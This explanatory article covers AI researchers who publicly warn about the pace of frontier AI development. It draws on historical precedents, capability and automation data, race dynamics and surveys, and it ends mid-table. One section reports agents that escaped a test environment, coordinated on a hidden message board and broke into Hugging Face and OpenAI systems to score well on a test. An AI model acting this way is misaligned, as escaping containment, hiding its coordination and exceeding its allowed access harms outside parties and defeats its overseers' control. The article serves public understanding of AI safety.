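# AI researchers who speak out about the pace of AI development

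## What does it mean for AI researchers to speak out, and where does the practice come from?

Some people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) say that it is advancing too fast and that the companies building it should not decide its direction alone. Most of them work, or used to work, at frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, which train the most capable general AI models. These current and former employees are insiders, who have seen unreleased models and internal test results that outsiders mostly haven't. Speaking out here means raising a concern about the technology, whether with a manager, a regulator, a newspaper or the public online.

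AI researchers who speak out include both people who train models and people who work on making them safe. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning. Colleagues who still worked there backed him, including Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, and Samuel Marks, who heads its Cognitive Oversight team (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also gave warnings that week, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). One Anthropic employee said Coxon "took the group chat public".

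Their central fear concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, and Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for solving it for superintelligence. AI systems also do more and more of the work of building better AI systems, which is called automated AI research, or recursive self-improvement when each improved system helps build the next. Insiders argue that capabilities are growing faster than anyone's means of controlling them, and that automation widens the gap. They also object to how the pace is decided. Executives at each company hurry because they fear leaving the field to less careful rivals, and the public that bears the risk has no say in the decision.

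They ask for different things. A pause would stop the training of more capable models for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Pacing would deliberately slow the growth of capabilities without stopping it. The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of the leading companies signed a petition asking the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" development. The Greek outlet Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* lists OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories. Other insiders ask only that a company keep the safety promises it has already made. Some protests have had little to do with pace. Google employees objected in 2018 to military work under Project Maven, and Timnit Gebru's break with Google in 2020 began with a paper on the harms of language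 models.

This kind of dissent is odd because the bosses often agree with it, as Amodei's signature suggests. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling on developers to slow the growth of capabilities. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had told staff that week that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. People inside these companies often argue less about whether the danger exists than about who slows down first.

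### Shares and contracts

An insider who speaks out may lose much more than a salary. AI companies pay staff partly in promised shares, which vest, or become the employee's own, in instalments. Suppose a researcher joins with a promise of shares worth $4 million, vesting evenly over four years. If she resigns after eighteen months, she keeps shares worth $1.5 million and forfeits the other $2.5 million. If the share price has tripled by then, the forfeited shares are worth $7.5 million.

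Staff at a private company must usually wait to sell even vested shares until the company organises a sale or lists on a stock exchange. Nolan reported that Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was preparing its own at a reported target of more than $1 trillion. So the people who gave warnings that summer had an unusual amount of money depending on their employers' reputations.

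Contracts can also restrict what people say after they leave a company. A non-disparagement agreement forbids a person to criticise the company. If the company ties the agreement to shares, a former employee who criticises it could lose savings held in those shares.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman (1970), in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, divided the responses of unhappy members of any organisation into exit, which is leaving, and voice, which is speaking up to try to put things right. Loyalty affects which they choose, since attached members are more inclined to stay and speak up.

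Exit and voice interfere with each other. Lowenstein (2025) retells Hirschman's example of affluent parents who respond to a declining public school by moving their children to private ones. The school does not depend on profit, so it has little reason to react, and the parents who stay and complain have lost their most influential allies. Similarly, each worried researcher who quits an AI company leaves its internal debate a little more one-sided.

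Hirschman at first assumed that exit generally required no sacrifice unless loyalty got in the way, while voice took time, effort and sometimes money. He later pointed to situations in which exit requires a sacrifice for other reasons. A clear case is an employee who would lose unvested shares by leaving.

A worried employee of an AI company has roughly five options. One is to argue inside the company, which is the plainest form of voice. Most of this happens privately, in office messaging channels, at dinners and in meetings with executives. The risk is that management gets used to it. City Ethics, an organisation concerned with local government, relays Hirschman's warning about the "official dissenter", a team member whose job is in effect to disagree. This person agrees to keep the process secret, and so gives up the strongest threat available, which is to resign and tell the public why.

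Going to an outsider, such as a regulator or a journalist, is also voice, but it carries more personal risk. In whistleblowing, an insider discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation. A protected disclosure is one for which the law forbids the employer to punish the employee. Legislators wrote these protections mainly for reports of lawbreaking, but building AI quickly is mostly legal.

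Signing a letter spreads the risk among many people. It also takes little effort, which limits how much a single signature proves. The Irish Times reported that some AI workers joked in September 2026 that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

A researcher who resigns quietly uses exit without voice. They are no longer complicit, a benefit that Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* puts first, but the company can hire a replacement and nobody outside learns why they left. Resigning publicly adds voice to exit. Hirschman noticed this combination in the hippies of the 1960s, who withdrew from ordinary society so conspicuously that it came close to protest. A public resignation is a strong signal because the researcher gives up so much to send it, and they can send it to a given employer only once.

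Leaving an AI company is only a partial exit. Hirschman described emigrants to America as able to stop caring about the places they had left, but a researcher who quits because superintelligence might kill everyone would still face that risk.

Loyalty among AI researchers can take the form of a belief that their own company is the most careful in the race. This belief may lead them to stay and argue, or to stay without arguing. When Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff in September 2026, she encouraged people who stay to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

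### Precedents, 1944 to 1975

Scientists had faced most of these choices before. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, worked on the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, because he feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944 it was clear that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and he asked to leave. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick dossier painting him as a spy. Its dates were easy to disprove, but the chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. They agreed he would say he was worried about his wife in Poland.

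In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once the German bomb was no longer a threat. Colleagues who shared his doubts said they stayed because they were curious whether the calculations would prove right, hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work. He asked only for permission to leave, and the project continued without him. His influence came later, when he began to speak out. He helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discussed the nuclear threat, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation.

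Others stayed on the project and argued from inside it. In June 1945 the physicist James Franck chaired a committee of seven at its Chicago laboratory. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) urged the US government not to drop the bomb on Japan without warning. The committee wanted a demonstration first, in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. They were mostly concerned with what would come after the war. They argued that secrecy could protect the country for a few years at most, because the basic physics was common knowledge, and that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. A surprise attack would also destroy the trust on which any international control of the weapon depended. The committee disclaimed authority on policy and justified speaking out, much as AI insiders do now, by saying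 they knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware".

The forecast held up well, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, but the request failed. Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide to Secretary of War Henry Stimson falsely told him that Stimson was away, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Four days later, a panel of the project's senior scientists, appointed to advise the government, disagreed with the report and found "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

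In July, Szilard (1945) and 69 colleagues made a narrower request. *A Petition to the President of the United States* asked Harry Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Neither Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before Hiroshima. Two later lists in the same archive file sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and note when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who published a transcription of the petition, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. The Franck committee became the core of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which began that September.

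Norbert Wiener was a mathematician whose theories of communication and control had helped the war effort. When a researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime paper to use on guided missiles, Wiener (1947) refused in *A Scientist Rebels*, a letter that *The Atlantic Monthly* printed. He wrote that Hiroshima had made it clear that supplying scientific information is not necessarily innocent. He conceded that his protest was a formality, since the researcher could get the paper elsewhere, but said he expected to publish nothing more that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". Missile development continued. According to *The New York Review of Books*, Wiener resolved to have nothing more to do with government or industry and gave much of his time to educating the public.

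Biologists in the 1970s asked for a pause in research and got one. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues called for a moratorium on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species. They feared that a common gut bacterium might carry cancer genes or resist antibiotics, and they wanted a halt until an international conference had assessed the hazards. Researchers everywhere complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. They decided, not unanimously, to resume under strict rules, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in July 1976. The rules matched each kind of experiment to a level of containment, from standard laboratory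 practice up to airlocks and a shower on the way out. Legislators also proposed controls, but none became law. NIH funded the vast majority of the work, however, and could withhold the money.

The harms feared from recombinant DNA research did not occur. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) counts hundreds of millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. People who warn about AI can cite this as evidence that a field can pause, assess the risks and resume with little disruption, while their critics can reply that alarmed experts are sometimes wrong about the danger.

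The moratorium was also less free of commercial interests than its reputation suggests. Yi (2025) points out in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Stanford University filed a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, while the moratorium was in force, and that Berg knew of the plans. Scientists at the University of California, San Francisco later broke the new rules in the race to clone insulin.

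### Where the comparison with AI fails

In 2017 a group of AI researchers invited comparison with the original Asilomar conference by meeting at the same conference centre, where they drew up 23 principles for AI. Harvard International Review notes that the choice of venue was deliberate. Blue and Hogan (2024) object that the organisers also copied the original conference's faults.

The larger problem is that the earlier scientists mostly worked for governments or universities. Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would work on questions "beset with economic self-interest", and Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* points out that most AI scientists work for private companies. In 1945 one president could have held back the bomb, and in 1976 one funder could cut off money to a laboratory that broke the rules. Nobody has that kind of control over frontier AI.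 A company that slows down alone may lose to a rival, perhaps a Chinese one, and companies that agree to slow down together fear antitrust trouble. Yi's evidence shows that the biologists had commercial temptations too, so the difference is one of degree. But most of the biotechnology industry grew up after the rules were in place, while in AI the commercial money came before the rules.

The biologists could also halt the dangerous experiments simply by not doing them. An AI employee who stops work stops very little.

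AI insiders can reach an audience far more easily than the Manhattan Project scientists could. The Franck Report was a secret document under the Espionage Act, and Szilard's petition never reached President Truman, to whom it was addressed. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

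### Chronology, 2015 to 2026

- **January 2015:** AI researchers sign an open letter calling for work on making AI robust and beneficial.
- **January 2017:** Researchers meeting at Asilomar agree on 23 principles for AI.
- **April 2018:** Google employees protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage.
- **December 2020:** Timnit Gebru, a leader of Google's AI ethics team, leaves after a dispute over a research paper; she says Google fired her.
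- **March 2023:** An open letter calls for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4.
- **May 2023:** Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, leaves Google to speak freely about AI's risks.
- **May 2023:** Researchers and executives sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- **November 2023:** OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman, who returns within a week.
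- **April 2024:** Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI governance, resigns from OpenAI.
- **May 2024:** Reporters reveal the non-disparagement terms in OpenAI's exit agreements.
- **June 2024:** Current and former employees of AI companies publish a letter claiming a "right to warn".
- **September 2025:** California enacts a law, SB 53, that protects some AI whistleblowers.
- **October 2025:** An open letter calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.
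- **July 2026:** OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.
- **July 2026:** More than 1,100 employees of AI companies sign the statement "Pacing the Frontier".
- **September 2026:** Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic, and Dario Amodei calls for slower development.

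## Why do some researchers say AI is being developed too fast?

When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic he gave recursive self-improvement as his reason, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). He expected it to produce "superhuman systems that can hack anything", and soon. Getting from that fear to a case for slowing down takes several steps. Insiders rarely set them all out in one place, but the argument runs roughly like this:

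1. AI capabilities are growing quickly.
2. AI systems that do AI research may make capabilities grow faster still.
3. Nobody knows how to align superintelligence, and alignment research is advancing more slowly than capabilities.
4. Competition stops any one company from slowing down alone.
5. So companies and governments should slow development together.

A person can take the conclusion seriously without being certain of the premises. Someone who gave each of the first four premises a 70% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all four are true at about 24%, which is high if everyone's life is at stake.

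### Capabilities are growing quickly

The most quoted figures come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and expresses their ability as a length of human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. To find it, the researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to the model. Models tend to fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so the researchers look for the length at which success drops to 50%. A model that completes nearly all the ten-minute tasks, half the two-hour ones and hardly any of the twenty-hour ones has a time horizon of about two hours.

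In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, which had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. By November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Doubling every 3.6 months produces tenfold growth in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the seven-month rate. If the faster trend held for another year, the horizon would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

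METR (2026) pointed out in January that a time horizon is not the length of time a model can work by itself, because models usually finish tasks much sooner than people do. The estimates are also rough. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards success and works best where a computer can check the answer. Progress on coding and mathematics may therefore be weak evidence of progress in judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than humans at scoring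 philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared the benchmark trend with records of what AI does inside Google and OpenAI. With a required success rate of 80% instead of 50%, AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for vague instructions and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 41 times too high for Google and 33 times too high for OpenAI. The gap at OpenAI also widened between June and October.

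Naam is right that the charts overstate what AI can do on an ordinary working day, but the same OpenAI data show fast growth. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates the share of research tasks that the company's agents (AI systems that carry out many steps on their own) completed without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

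That puts the 50% mark at OpenAI at roughly two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure. METR had expected a gap of up to that size, since an expert who knows the code can work much faster than the skilled outsiders METR times. Even a hundredfold gap would close in fewer than seven doublings, which would take about two years at METR's rate. So the disagreement is about whether performance on real work keeps growing as fast as performance on tests, and Naam's evidence that it doesn't covers only a few months.

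### Automated AI research may speed up progress further

In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an unusually detailed account of how it uses its own model, Claude. The company reported that by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic conceded that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

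Claude also improved at running experiments. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sped the code up threefold on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview sped it up about 52-fold. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. Anthropic picked 129 moments when its researchers had gone down an unproductive path and asked models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session had turned out, judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researchers had chosen well, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

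Anthropic then let METR investigate for 11 weeks. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models on an internal index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI but called that figure uncertain. The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

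The doubling matters partly because Anthropic had already tied some of its safety plans to it. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that the company plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic said its models had not reached that point. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the new findings as a sign that the models had reached it.

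Outsiders must take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding is hard to reconcile with METR's 80% figure, and the redactions make it hard to determine who is right.

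There is also a mathematical reason to expect less than a runaway. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, offers one explanation. If a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by

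1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

With *s* = 12 and *p* = 0.55, the formula gives about 2, so a twelvefold gain on 55% of the work would only double the overall pace. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the pace would increase only about 2.2 times. The staff may have overestimated their gains, but the formula shows how much the remaining human work limits the overall pace. Anthropic has already found that people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

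Anthropic responds that most AI research consists of small improvements, in which researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is good at that, so progress could speed up a great deal even if humans still chose every research direction. The share of automated work can also keep rising. If it reached 90%, the same twelvefold gain would make the whole process nearly six times faster. METR saw no strong evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress within a year, though it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more.

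OpenAI's results suggest that automation is arriving unevenly. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier OpenAI report from September, sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. This is not yet full recursive self-improvement, but it makes the second premise much harder to dismiss than it was a year ago.

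### Alignment research is falling behind

Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that executives soften their language for the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. Hubinger, the alignment lead, replied that Coxon was correct, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger also admitted that the company has no plan yet for superintelligence, which is probably more informative than his fear because it concerns the state of his own field.

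OpenAI also said in September that it does not yet know how to get safely to full, aligned self-improvement, and that it cannot assume safety research will keep pace. This is difficult partly because a computer can't easily check whether a model would behave well in an untested situation, the way it can check whether code runs. More capable systems can also become harder to monitor. Anthropic worries that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound as each model builds the next.

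Rodriguez points out that if AI models help build their successors, faster development leaves researchers less time to check each model before it starts work on the next one.

The most hopeful objection is that AI can do alignment research too. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between the results from weak supervision and the results from training on correct answers. Two humans closed about 23% of that gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97% using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. OpenAI pursues automated research partly because it hopes for results like this.

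But the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, and humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The research was also of a kind that a computer can score. If the hardest parts of alignment depend on judgement that nobody can score automatically, automation will help capabilities more than safety. OpenAI has responded by putting more people on the problem, and staff time recorded for safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September. This figure measures effort, and nobody has a measure of progress in alignment comparable to the time horizon.

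### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Thousands of agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board as they worked together to do well on a test, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

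OpenAI found that the agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure. On 20 July it temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, together with Greenblatt, later spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating what the agents had done and why. OpenAI released its technical report in late August, and METR and Redwood published their analysis at the same time.

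Researchers cite the incident because it combined several things they had warned about. The agents coordinated, got past the barriers around them and harmed an outside company in pursuit of a good test result. This required neither hatred of humans nor a grand plan. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called it "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get".

OpenAI tightened its controls, but the researchers Axios cited doubted that security alone would prevent a repeat of the incident as agents become more capable. A sceptic could see it as a security failure that better engineering would fix. METR wants independent investigators to find the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, they would need, among other things, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the freedom to rerun the models in similar situations. They might also remove parts of the training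 data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

The incident is good evidence that a leading company can lose control of agents it is testing. It is weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, since OpenAI regained control and the agents were far from superintelligent.

### Why each company races

According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), Coxon complained that Anthropic and OpenAI were more focused on beating each other than on acting responsibly. This can happen even when both companies would rather slow down.

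Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, compete for a market worth 100 units. Each can race or go slowly. If they make the same choice, they split the market evenly. If only one races, it takes 90 and leaves 10 for the other. Racing also raises the risk of a disaster that destroys the market, from 10% if both go slowly to 20% if one races and 40% if both race. Each company's expected payoff is its share of the market multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster.

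| | Birch goes slowly | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder goes slowly** | Alder 45, Birch 45 | Alder 8, Birch 72 |
| **Alder races** | Alder 72, Birch 8 | Alder 30, Birch 30 |

If Birch goes slowly, Alder does better by racing, getting 72 instead of 45. If Birch races, Alder still does better by racing, getting 30 instead of 8. Birch reasons the same way. Both companies therefore race and get 30 each, although they would each have gotten 45 if both had gone slowly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

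The example counts only the revenue a company would lose in a disaster. Suppose each company also counts the death of its owners as a loss of 300 units. Going slowly is then the better choice whatever the rival does. Executives who say they fear extinction may keep racing because they think their own restraint would hardly reduce the danger. If Birch would push the risk to 40% by racing alone, Alder can't reduce it by going slowly and would only lose its market share. Alder would then race if Birch raced, and slow down if it could be sure that Birch would too. Anthropic describes its own position in a similar way, saying it expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

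Verification would help in either version, even if the inspectors were imperfect. If the two companies in the table agreed to slow down, inspectors might catch a company cheating early enough for the other to start racing too. A company that cheats gets 72 if it escapes notice and 30 if it is caught, compared with 45 for keeping the agreement. Cheating is therefore worse on average than keeping the agreement once the inspectors have more than about a 64% chance of catching it.

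Inspectors would find it hard to verify a pause in AI development. Anthropic notes that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that the computers that run them have many other uses. Companies in several countries would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Countries have built inspection systems for weapons before, but building the trust and infrastructure took decades.

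OpenAI's two-week pause shows that a company can sometimes slow down alone despite competition. But OpenAI's own data suggest that such a step may achieve little, because a rule that covers one model may mostly move the work to others. In August the company put extra restrictions on Astra, its most advanced class of model, after early evidence of dangerous hacking ability. The following week, the computing power allocated to Astra fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, but other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost.

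### Slowing down together

Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called in September for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to impose mandatory safety rules. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's similar call, while Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Donald Trump opposed it.

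Even a reader who accepts all four premises could reject the conclusion. A slowdown that binds only careful companies might let careless ones catch up, which Anthropic gives as a reason to be cautious about slowing down. A slowdown would also delay any benefits of AI in medicine and science. Someone who thinks the risk of disaster is small, or that waiting won't reduce it, may reasonably decide that the delay isn't worth it. The case for slowing down therefore depends on using the extra time well, for alignment research and for building ways to check on rivals.

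Forlini (2026) objected that Coxon's viral post never answered the most essential question: what people are supposed to do. According to Zvi in *AI #197*, Amodei has since written a second essay that sets out five things AI legislation should include.

### Other grounds for unease

Many AI researchers who speak out worry more about present harms than about superintelligence. Timnit Gebru's dispute with Google concerned a paper she wrote with the linguist Emily Bender and others. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) warned that large language models used a great deal of energy, absorbed prejudices from their training text and produced fluent writing that readers could mistake for a sign of understanding. Gebru and Bender have also argued that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that companies are causing now. They and the researchers who fear extinction could still agree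 on some measures, such as slower releases, which would leave more time to test for both bias and danger. But a pause on training new models would not address harm from models already in use.

Some researchers worry that AI could concentrate power even if alignment succeeds. Rulers and business owners have always needed many people to work for them, and those people can refuse. Anthropic imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or more, and warns that the same technology could let an authoritarian government watch its whole population. An AI system that reliably obeys its owner would make this problem worse if the owner were a tyrant.

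Other objections concern companies' business models rather than AI's capabilities. Zoë Hitzig, an economist and researcher, resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In *The New York Times*, she argued that people had told the chatbot about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior motive. Advertising, she said, would give the company a reason to exploit that information.

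### Researchers who reject the argument

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, set out the most developed alternative view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because inventions have to be turned into useful products and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Hospitals and other places where mistakes can kill people are slow to adopt new tools. On this view, AI's test scores can rise rapidly without an equally rapid rise in its power over the world.

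Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that safety depends on solving alignment first. They argue that companies can limit what an AI system has access to, monitor it and shut it down, as they do with other risky machinery. A system that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail at small jobs long before anyone gave it a large one. They also don't think careful companies always lose to their competitors. Uber and Cruise both had serious accidents with driverless cars and later gave up their programmes, while the more careful Waymo kept going. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient to AI's failures than restrict who may develop it, partly because restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies.

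This argument is strong for the economy at large but weaker inside AI companies, where adoption has been extremely quick. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of coding agents, valued at list prices, rose from a little over $600 in mid-August 2026 to $2,400 in October. Automated AI research could advance a long way before most hospitals had changed anything. The Hugging Face incident also happened during testing, before customers could reject a faulty product. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that better controls would have contained the agents, and they may be right, but a leading company didn't have those controls.

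Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, rejects an earlier step in the argument. He thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, because they learn mostly from text and lack a working model of the physical world. He has also long argued that intelligence does not create a wish to dominate, and that engineers can build AI systems around objectives and guardrails that keep them safe.

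Progress since then has made the first claim harder to defend, at least for work done on a computer. Rodriguez notes that AI has helped settle a mathematical problem open for 87 years. LeCun could answer that proofs are unusually easy to check, and Anthropic still thinks progress could stall until somebody finds a new architecture. But if AI systems can do much of the research, they might help find it.

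The agents that entered Hugging Face's systems were only trying to do well on a test, not to dominate anyone. LeCun's guardrails would have to hold against systems smarter than their designers, and building such guardrails is the problem that Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan to solve.

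## Do most AI researchers agree, and how far should insiders be believed?

Famous researchers can be found on both sides of this argument, so surveys are a better guide to what the rest of the field thinks. Researchers are split over whether AI development should slow down. Few say extinction is their biggest worry, but more than half see at least a 5% chance of extinction or something about as bad. Most respondents in the largest survey work at universities or research organisations, so it is a weaker guide to opinion inside the frontier AI companies.

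### Do researchers want AI to slow down?

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the best-known survey in October 2023. It wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 people responded, 15% of those with working addresses (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). In one question, it asked respondents what speed of worldwide AI progress over the next five years would make them feel "most optimistic for humanity's future". They had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they could ignore the fear of falling behind a rival.

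Slightly more researchers wanted faster progress (38%) than slower progress (about 35%, with 30% choosing "somewhat" slower and 5% "much" slower), while 27% chose the current speed. But that was three years ago. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and in late 2025 it was still describing the results as coming soon.

A team at University College London (UCL) ran a larger survey in the summer of 2024, and the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) reports the first results, from 4,260 researchers. Four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). Those who disagreed did not necessarily want to slow down, since anyone happy with the present pace would also disagree.

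The most recent figures come from an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers, which the Romanian outlet Playtech covered in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Nearly 40% wanted the most advanced systems to develop more slowly. About 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of more than nine percentage points, so the poll can't show whether opinion has shifted since 2023. On these figures, a large minority of the field agrees with the researchers who call for a slowdown.

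They are closer to the American public. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 55% thought slowing down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

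Support for stopping AI depends on how pollsters describe the proposal. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely, and that most thought the US must develop it faster than China. Data for Progress asked likely voters about a bill that would pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules, and permanently ban superintelligence. According to Common Dreams, 68% supported the bill.

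### How wording changes the answers

Grace and colleagues also asked each respondent one of three randomly assigned versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What would cause it | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
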